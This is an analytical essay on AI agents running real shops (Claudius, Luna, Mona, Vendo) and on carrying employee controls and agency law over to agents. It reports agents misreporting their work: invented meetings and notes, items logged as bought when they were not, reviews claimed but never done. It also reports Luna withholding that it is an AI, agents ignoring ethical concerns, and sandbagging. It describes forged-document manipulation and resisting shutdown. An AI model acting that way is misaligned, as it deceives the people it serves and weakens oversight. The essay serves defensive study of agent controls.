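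Developers can train models to resist deception, so The Decoder draws too sharp a contrast between people who can learn and models that need repair. In one study, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simulated scams and reduced the scams' success rate from 84.3% to 38.8%, which would still be far too high for an agent handling money. If every copy of an agent runs on the same model, a trick that fools one may fool them all. A team of employees shares this weakness only in part, because its members differ from one another. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families.

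Limiting the damage helps under either explanation. OpenAI recommends designing systems to limit the consequences of successful manipulation, and David C recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what it can do. If the shop's payment software blocks any refund above $100, a deceived agent cannot refund $400, whether it believed a lie or followed a hidden instruction.

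## What happened when AI agents ran real shops

Since 2025, AI agents have run several small shops with real customers and money. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well agents run businesses, set up all the experiments described here, some with Anthropic. The first agents controlled prices and stock, and later ones could also spend money and choose staff.

### Project Vend, phase one

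In the first half of 2025, Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. According to Anthropic, Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make its purchases. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

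Claudius was free to set prices, and its most expensive mistakes involved them. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a cube of tungsten, an expensive metal. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost and sold many of them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost every customer worked there. Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

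Claudius also missed chances to make money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic had let Claudius set prices, so none of these decisions exceeded its authority. Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, however persuasive the customers were.

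Claudius also made up facts about the business, such as an account on the payment app Venmo for customers to pay into. On March 31, 2025, it claimed to have discussed restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

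Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed on this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

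Claudius did not carry out its threat to change suppliers, and could hardly have done so without real email or a way to pay. The false note was potentially more harmful, because Claudius relied on its notes as long-term memory, and an invented event in them could influence its later decisions.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It thought better instructions and tools could fix many of the failures, and it blamed the discounts partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant.

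### Phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second attempt with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius received a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. Anthropic still withheld the payment interface to make sure Claudius checked with a human before buying anything. Anthropic added no defences against manipulation.

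Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, partly to stop the discounts and gifts of phase one. The manager was an AI agent called Seymour Cash, with the title of CEO. Cash set sales targets, and under its rules every financial decision needed its approval and every price needed a margin of at least 50%.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

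Counting only discounts makes the CEO look stricter than it was, because a refund or store credit gives up the whole price and a discount gives up only part of it. For example, a shop that gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 would lose $300. If it then gave 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would lose $340. Anthropic does not publish the amounts for its own shop, but it says the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO.

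Anthropic had more praise for a simple procedure introduced in phase two, which required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. In phase one, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under the new procedure, prices went up and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic counts such procedures among its most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory, because a checklist helps workers avoid mistakes that others have already made. It attributes the poor record of the CEO, Cash, partly to Cash running on the same underlying model as Claudius and sharing its blind spots.

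Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People could still easily lead Claudius into trouble, as three incidents show.

An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference between that price and the January market price. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

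In the second incident, an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the offer would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

The third concerned who would be CEO. While employees were voting on a name for the new CEO agent, one of them claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Cash.

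### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic then let outsiders try both versions. Wall Street Journal journalist Joanna Stern hosted Claudius at the paper for three weeks from mid-November 2025 and described the result in an article that To Vima, a Greek news site, republished. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The machine had no sensors or door locks, so Claudius relied on Stern to record what was inside and on customers to pay honestly.

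The first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, enforced its rules while only a few people could write to it. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced that everything would be free, supposedly for one day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and must stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero.

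Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius had falsely claimed to have left there.

At Anthropic, Claudius had to check with a human before buying things. If the same rule applied in the newsroom, someone there approved the PlayStation order. Human approval does little to protect a business if the person approving is curious to see what will happen.

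After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash as CEO. Cash ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and unusual requests. Long then returned with a forged PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also brought minutes of an invented board meeting that named colleagues as directors. According to the documents, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two discussed it, Cash accepted it and everything became free again.

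Adding a second agent had not made the business much harder to deceive. Cash's approval protected the business only while Cash believed it was in charge, and the documents gave it a reason to believe it wasn't. Checking with Andon Labs would have exposed the vote as false. If the checkout software had let only a named member of staff set prices to zero, the forgery could have convinced both agents without changing any price.

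Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals and rules as its context filled with messages. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for weaknesses, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers customers. Neither explanation has much bearing on Barry's demand or Long's PDF, which were plausible enough that even an agent with a perfect memory would have needed to check them.

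### Andon Market in San Francisco

On April 10, 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop run by Luna, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, says the founders gave Luna one mission, to turn a profit. Unlike Claudius, Luna could spend money directly. It ran the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and a payment card, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs remained the legal employer. Its staff also handle personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

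| | What Luna did | What Andon Labs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the design and opening hours, hired painters | Signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained permits |
| Money | Bought stock, paid contractors, set prices | Provided $100,000 and the card |
| Staff | Advertised jobs, interviewed, chose people, set shifts | Employs the workers and guarantees their pay |
| Cancelled shifts | Could cancel a shift | Arranges pay for the worker |

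RetailWire reports that Luna interviewed applicants by video call for five to fifteen minutes and offered jobs to about half of them. Luna told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, reasoning that disclosing this "would confuse candidates" and deter good ones. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Applicants who never asked had to decide on a job without knowing that an AI would manage them, although withholding that fact was not a fabrication. Luna paid one worker $24 an hour and the other two, both women, $22, and told The New York Times that the first had more experience. None of the three received health benefits.

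Luna made false statements. RetailWire cites an NBC News report that Luna claimed the shop sold tea when it did not. An archived copy of Andon Market's website calls the business "AI-owned" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner", although Andon Labs had signed the lease and funded the shop. A supplier who read this might think Luna could commit the business to anything, and whether the business would have to honour such a commitment is a legal question.

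OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, counts Luna's false statements and surveillance of workers as actual harm rather than a risk. It also mentions an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, which it attributes to a system error.

Luna also made mistakes with stock and staffing. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept ordering candles. It scheduled no one for opening day, and within two weeks it had confused the rota so badly that the shop closed for three days. All of these decisions were within its authority. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and consults "the Board" when it gets stuck. The post answered people who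 had asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made.

### The dismissal

People at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker, which news outlets reported in August 2026 as Luna firing the worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that request.

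Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, attributes more of the process to Luna, which he says informed the worker and the other staff. But he also thinks the project's founders seem to have led Luna to its decision. Asking a manager whether an employee is still a good fit, just after reminding it of the attendance rules, does suggest an answer. The case is therefore weak evidence of whom Luna would have dismissed if nobody had intervened.

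Barmann also describes a dispute over the company card. Luna let the worker use it to buy snacks and then withdrew permission, but the worker went anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to stop because nobody else was in the shop. Luna had no practical way to make a person in the building obey its orders.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He has also warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, which might make future agents quicker to fire people. Luna quickly chose a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and who Andon Labs thought might be underqualified. A bad hire would have put the shop at risk, but in either case the worker's pay and legal protection did not depend on Luna.

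### The shop's finances

Andon Market had lost $13,000 by late April. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Four months after opening, the shop had still not made a profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a visitor's report under a headline that said the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

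Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and one attendant at $22 an hour would add about $176, based on the 56 weekly opening hours listed on the website. That leaves about $74 a day for everything else, including the goods. If Luna meant $500 in sales, the shop could break even only if its goods cost less than 15% of their selling price. The estimate is more reasonable if Luna meant $500 after paying for the goods, but then sales would have to be much higher.

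### The Stockholm café

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini model. The company gave Mona a budget of about $21,000 and full control over the opening, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Andon Labs told the agent to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it lacked. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. It also designed the menu, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire (Euronews, 2026).

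Mona's orders showed little understanding of the café. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

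These mistakes cost Andon Labs money, but others took up outsiders' time. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona later obtained the permit. When it needed to cancel or change an order, Mona sent suppliers several emails at a time with the subject "EMERGENCY". It also often messaged the baristas outside working hours.

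Willison, a software developer, considers this unethical because the police and the suppliers had not agreed to take part. He argues that a person should approve any action that affects people outside an experiment. His proposal would catch the invented sketch but also remove much of the autonomy that Andon Labs wanted to test, since most of a café manager's work involves outsiders. Andon Labs could instead require approval for fewer actions, such as applications to public authorities and changes to orders already placed.

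The police website did not require BankID, the electronic identification that many Swedish services use. If it had, Mona would probably have needed a person to sign in, and that person might have noticed the drawing.

UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening but had spent much of its budget on setting up. Petersson told Fortune that it also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The inspection result is evidence about working conditions at the time of the visit rather than about Mona's judgement as a manager.

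Lichtenberg also describes a shorter test around the beginning of June. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff. This looks better than Cash's response to the forged minutes, but a request for forbidden goods is easier to spot as suspicious than a board's decision to give away snacks. Vendo was less reliable with ordinary work. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

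### How far the evidence goes

None of these experiments had a control group, such as a human manager given the same shop, rent and budget. A person might also lose money selling candles on an expensive street, so Andon Market's losses don't show how much worse Luna is than a human manager. Petersson says he doesn't think humans could do much better with the vending machines, but he offers no comparison either.

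The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend has several possible causes. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and added the CEO. It also says that employees grew tired of asking for discounts, which would have helped the business even if Claudius had not improved. Anthropic's view that procedures helped more than the CEO is plausible given the rise in refunds, but it is a judgement by people who watched the shop. Running two otherwise identical machines, one with the CEO and one without, would have tested the CEO's effect better.

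Many customers, including employees and journalists, were playing, and they tried tricks that most people buying a drink would never attempt, so the newsroom's losses probably overstate what an ordinary office would suffer. But these customers had little to gain beyond free snacks and a good story. A shop with valuable stock would attract people who could make real money from a trick and would keep it secret if it worked. The published accounts also cover memorable mistakes more than the many routine decisions that went well, and Barmann regards Andon Market as partly a marketing tool for Andon Labs, so the accounts can't be used to calculate an error rate.

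These trials show that an agent can hold a shop's prices steady for days and then give everything away because of one false document. They also suggest the harm depended on what each agent could complete alone. Claudius could change prices, so its discounts took effect at once, and Luna could use a card, so the candles arrived. The onion contract, the job offer and Mihir's appointment failed because somebody happened to notice them in time. Anthropic's employees were reading Claudius's messages partly for entertainment, and few businesses could count on such close supervision.

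## Comparing AI agents with employees and contractors

Much of the advice about AI agents borrows from companies' long experience of entrusting money and records to fallible people. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) quotes a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that every company's IT department will become the human resources department for its AI agents. Other writers compare agents with contractors, customer-service workers, or insiders who might abuse their access. Each comparison leads to different recommendations for controlling agents.

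### Four comparisons

Managers usually start a new employee on limited work and add responsibilities later. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends the same for agents, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* likewise advises companies to begin with limited access. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) adds that each agent should have its own digital identity and permissions, along with deterministic controls, which are rules that software applies the same way every time. *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority* (Chandra) points out that no company would let a new employee change supplier details, approve payments and settle disputes just because they had a brilliant interview. It also proposes giving an agent separate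 permissions for preparing a payment and releasing it.

A contractor works to a written scope and collects payment once the client accepts the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents. A principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splits it into smaller tasks that someone can verify that way. Software holds the payment in escrow until the work passes verification. The agent doing the work also deposits a stake it can lose. The principal has a fixed period to challenge the work by posting a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles any dispute that software cannot. An agent that subcontracts part of the job remains responsible for all of it.

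This scheme only partly suits an agent that issues refunds. The shop can check a claim about a lost parcel against the courier's records, but it has no similar way to check whether an annoyed customer deserves a goodwill payment. Also, escrow holds back the contractor's fee, whereas a mistaken refund leaves the shop's account immediately.

Clients also need enough expertise to judge what they receive. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) describes how Boeing left major sections of its 787 aircraft to a global network of suppliers. The programme was nearly three years late, and Spinellis says outsourcing had weakened Boeing's ability to see and fix problems at their source.

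In March 2026, OpenAI compared an AI agent with a customer-service worker whom outsiders may mislead or threaten. The worker can give refunds and gift cards for problems such as slow delivery or damaged goods. The worker's employer sets rules for this but expects some customers to deceive the worker anyway, for instance by claiming that a refund never arrived. Others may threaten harm unless they get one. The employer therefore doesn't rely on the worker's judgement alone. Its software limits how much a customer can receive in refunds and flags possible phishing emails, so that fooling one worker does limited damage.

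OpenAI advises developers to implement the controls that a human agent should have in a similar situation. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says relying on this will not always be feasible or cost-effective. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) would give a customer-service agent less authority than the worker in OpenAI's example. They would let it gather information and suggest common solutions, but have people decide on accommodations, especially those with legal or financial consequences.

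Security teams use the term "insider threat" for people who misuse legitimate access, through malice or recklessness. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* applies the term to AI agents. When someone joins a company, administrators often copy an existing set of permissions instead of working out the minimum that person needs. The article says this has been manageable because employees understand context and fear the consequences of overstepping, whereas an agent will exploit every permission it has. The claim about agents is too strong, since Jarvis, an agent in *Agents of Chaos*, refused to alter stored emails that it was able to change. But a company cannot count on such refusals. The article recommends regular permission audits, procedures for revoking access quickly, and composite identities, which link each agent to the person instructing it so that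 records show both.

### The argument from human institutions

These comparisons rest on a common argument, which Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, makes explicitly. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations entrust work to people who make mistakes, lie and get conned.
2. They keep the harm tolerable through limits, separation of duties and audit, without needing anyone to be perfectly reliable.
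3. AI agents fail in similar ways.
4. The same controls should therefore keep the harm from agents tolerable.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that nobody can complete it alone. At the shop, for example, one person might approve large refunds and another might release the money.

Employees make mistakes, lie and get conned, and formal controls are only part of how organisations keep them behaving well. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) takes from economics the view that institutions work by redirecting self-interest. Property rights, for instance, make theft a worse option than trade without making people less greedy. Infosecurity Magazine's point about copied permissions fits this view, because a company that gives an agent an employee's permissions copies the access without the fear of consequences that made it safe.

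### Barings Bank

Formal controls can also fail with people. Spinellis gives the example of Barings, a 230-year-old British bank that collapsed in 1995. One of its traders, Nick Leeson, effectively controlled both the trading and the back office, which records and settles trades. Reporting lines were ambiguous, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. He traded without authorisation and concealed the losses until they brought down the bank. According to Spinellis, the inquiry blamed managers rather than delegation itself, because they had failed to understand the activity they had delegated, separate duties, establish controls and act on warnings.

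A back office can check a trader only if someone else runs it. Leeson ran the back office that should have revealed his own trading losses. The shop would make the same mistake as Leeson's employer if its agent both issued refunds and kept the only record of them. Leeson hid his losses deliberately, but the shop could lose track of its money even if the agent didn't mean to hide anything.

Barings therefore supports the argument from human institutions only with a qualification. Separation of duties protects an organisation when different people are in charge of each duty, but at Barings one person ran both the trading desk and the back office.

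### Incentives and punishment

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) examines whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for unreliable human agents, would work on AI agents. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone who acts for another person knows more than that person and may have different interests. He finds difficulties with applying each of the three remedies to AI agents.

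Employers use bonuses, profit shares and penalties to align an employee's interests with their own. An AI agent has no pay to adjust in this way. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers might be able to make an agent care about money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. For example, a refund agent that cared about its own balance might have a reason to reject valid claims.

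Kolt also argues that incentives address disloyalty, a common reason human agents do harm, whereas AI agents often do harm because they lack competence. A bonus wouldn't help an agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. However, agents in the OverclaimBench tests claimed to have reviewed files that they could have opened but didn't, which looks more like shirking than inability. Offering the agent more money wouldn't fix this either, so the developer has to change how it trains the model.

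Punishment has similar limits. Fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom, but AI agents value neither by default. An agent also has no assets, so a shop can't recover a stolen or mistaken payment from it. The shop can prevent further errors by no longer using the agent, but the prospect of dismissal won't make the agent more careful beforehand. Kolt adds that shutting down an agent may be disruptive if important work depends on it, and that an agent designed to value its freedom might resist.

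Schneier and Sanders are more optimistic about managing agents like people. They recall that early users of ChatGPT and similar models seemed to get better answers by offering a cash tip or threatening a punishment. This is weak evidence that incentives can control an agent. The user never paid the tip, so the wording of the request changed the answer. Customers can write the same words, so if a shop's refund agent responds to threats, customers can exploit it, as OpenAI's example of a threatening customer suggests.

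Financial penalties can still work on the companies and people behind an agent. If an outside supplier provides the shop's agent and deposits a stake, the supplier has a reason to improve the agent. If the shop runs the agent itself, a stake would punish nobody because the shop would forfeit the money to itself.

### Monitoring without deterrence

Checking people's work finds errors and discourages dishonesty, because employees know that someone may look. With an agent, a company can rely only on finding errors. Suppose the shop reviews a random 5% of the 700 refunds its agent settles each month, or 35 refunds. If 14 of the 700 are wrong, the review has only about an even chance of including at least one of them. With a human clerk, the possibility of a check might also have prevented some dishonest refunds outside the sample.

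Kolt expects monitoring to be expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and difficult when decisions are hard to evaluate, as many business judgements are. He cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of asking people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have their own weaknesses. Spinellis adds that managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people but have little practice in spotting fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise.

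### Speed, memory and uneven skill

The argument from human institutions also depends on agents failing in the ways people do. Claudius gave discounts to persuasive customers, as an inexperienced shop assistant might. But a similar mistake can have very different consequences when an agent makes it. Spinellis notes that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person completes one, and so turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors.

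Suppose one refund request in ten concerns a used product, which the shop's policy excludes, and the agent misreads the policy as covering it. If the agent handles 700 requests in a month, it will approve 70 refunds by mistake. If five clerks shared those requests equally and one misread the policy, that clerk would approve about 14. Using more copies of the agent would not help, since each would probably misread the policy the same way.

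A clerk who falls for a trick will usually remember it and may warn colleagues, but an agent may have no record of an earlier deception unless its software supplies one. Ash, for instance, identified an impostor in one channel and then believed the same false identity in another. However, an operator that knows about a trick can add a warning to every copy's instructions at once. This is faster than retraining a team, though the agents may not follow the warning.

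Employees can also stop a bad instruction by objecting to it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the orders that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. They warn that an agent's zone may include any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a misunderstanding can pass through several agents unchallenged. For example, an order for thousands of unneeded napkins wouldn't trigger a safety rule.

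Interviews are a weaker guide to agents than to people because an agent's skills can be so uneven that success at one task is weaker evidence of success at the next. An employer may reasonably assume that a person who can obtain permits and negotiate contracts also knows that a café without a stove can't cook eggs. Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, managed the permits but ordered eggs even though the café had no stove.

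Even a test on the right task may mislead. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed below their ability. The experiments took place in controlled settings, so they don't show how often this happens at work. A more ordinary problem is that a provider can change its model without notice, as Spinellis points out. The shop might test one model in March and unknowingly use another to issue refunds in April.

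### Dividing duties between agents

If no single employee should both approve and release a large refund, the shop might give each task to a different agent. How much protection this offers depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts a share p of customers' false claims. The share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each agent accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If the two always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1), it is 10%, and the second agent adds no protection. For agents that share a model, as Claudius and its manager Seymour Cash did, the correlation may well be high.

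Waites tries to make agents' checks more independent by giving each agent different information. In his document-writing system, a Composer drafts the text and a Corroborator compares it with the sources. A Critic judges the argument without access to the sources. Organisations mostly have to trust people to keep such boundaries, as when a journal asks reviewers not to identify an anonymous author. Software can withhold the information, so Waites argues that these boundaries can be stricter for agents than for people.

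In Waites's system, the Corroborator found at least one unsupported claim in 381 of 733 drafts, or 52%. In one project, the system had to write a literature review from a search transcript containing only titles, authors' names and snippets. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. The Critic gave a later version, which only listed the available details, 28 out of 100. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85. Dividing the work among agents had made an honest refusal more successful than a fabrication, without using money or fear as incentives.

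Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of genuine quality control. But a coin toss would produce a similar split, and no panel of experts checked the verdicts. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, and Waites did not compare the system with a single agent doing the same work. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under his direction. He presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments, and they don't yet show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

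*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that dividing work can make agents' behaviour worse. In its consultancy tests, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others focused on their own sub-tasks, ignored the concerns and left the senders out of later emails. The paper warns that a reviewer can make work appear supervised when it isn't, because each agent treats the problem as someone else's responsibility. It compares this with human organisations in which well-intentioned people fail because information does not reach those who need it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) also warns that institutions can improve agents' collective performance without directing it to desirable ends, and argues that legitimate human authority should decide the goals and acceptable risks.

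### Advantages over employees

Some differences make agents easier to control than people. Kolt notes that developers can make an agent automatically record its activities in detail, whereas an employer often depends on an employee's memory. These records partly make up for the lost deterrence. Because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, staff who find one mistaken refund for a used product can search the logs for others like it. Chandra says a fluent explanation generated afterwards cannot replace such records, and Kolt cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

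Companies can also test agents in ways they can't test people. A shop could show its agent the same forged letter 1,000 times, changing one detail at a time, without the agent remembering the earlier attempts. Kolt mentions a study in which researchers deliberately built deceptive models to find out whether safety measures would work on them, an experiment no employer could run and repeat with a clerk. But Kolt stresses that researchers still understand little about how large models work internally, and that outsiders have limited information about how companies build and test them.

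Finally, a company can withdraw an agent's access immediately, with no notice period or hearing. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software automatically cancel an agent's credentials, including any it has passed to other agents, when the agent's behaviour looks suspicious. This stops further damage, but Chandra points out that it doesn't reverse a payment or retrieve disclosed information.

### Which controls carry over

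Controls used for employees and contractors will work for AI agents only where they do not depend on the agent's motives. A refund cap limits what a clerk can refund whether the clerk is dishonest, careless or deceived, and it limits an agent just as well. Controls that work by making someone want to behave well have little effect on agents.

| Control | Effect on people | Effect on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
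| Refund cap in the payment software | Limits the loss | The same |
| Separation of duties | Prevents one person from completing and hiding a fraud | Similar, if the agents or people involved don't make the same mistakes |
| Audit | Finds errors and deters dishonesty | Finds errors, but offers no reliable deterrence |
| Payment on inspected results | Gives a contractor a reason to do good work | Gives the agent's supplier a reason to improve it |
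| Bonuses and promotion | Reward good work | No reliable effect |
| Dismissal | Removes a worker and warns others | Removes access |
| Prosecution and recovery of losses | Deter theft and may return the money | Work only against people or companies behind the agent |

Asking what controls should apply to a human in the same job, as OpenAI advises, is a good start, but it may lead a company to set an agent's limits too high. An employer that lets a clerk refund up to $500 is relying partly on the clerk's wish to keep the job and stay out of court. An agent lacks those restraints, so the company needs to give it either a lower limit or stronger checks.

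## Who is bound when an agent exceeds its authority

A shop may tell its refund agent to pay no more than $100, but customers usually haven't seen that instruction. Suppose a $500 coat arrives damaged and the agent promises the customer a full refund. A cap in the payment software can stop the agent from sending $500, but not from promising it. The customer can claim the money from the shop, and the internal limit may not be a defence.

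### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceeded their instructions. The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main provisions are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to do so. Instructions are rarely complete, so actual authority includes implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An instruction to settle complaints about lost parcels would imply permission to contact the courier, but it could not imply permission to refund $500 when the shop has set a limit of $100. The agent therefore has no actual authority to promise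 that refund.

Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. Actual authority depends instead on what the agent reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains. If the shop's website invites customers to settle complaints with the agent, a customer might reasonably believe that it can refund the price of a damaged coat. The shop could then owe her $500 despite the limit. Her case would be much weaker if the agent had promised $500 for a $40 order, because most people would suspect a mistake.

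The agent's own assurances are not enough to bind the shop. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the agent invents a manager's approval for the $500, the customer still has to point to something the shop did. The shop's acts may be hard to separate from the agent's, since everything the agent writes appears on the shop's website.

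Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the shop advertises a $200 limit for one weekend and then lowers it, a customer who saw the advertisement may still reasonably rely on it on Monday. Under the Restatement, a principal whose agent buys goods without revealing whom it acts for also cannot rely on secret instructions that gave the agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have expected.

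### Moffatt v. Air Canada

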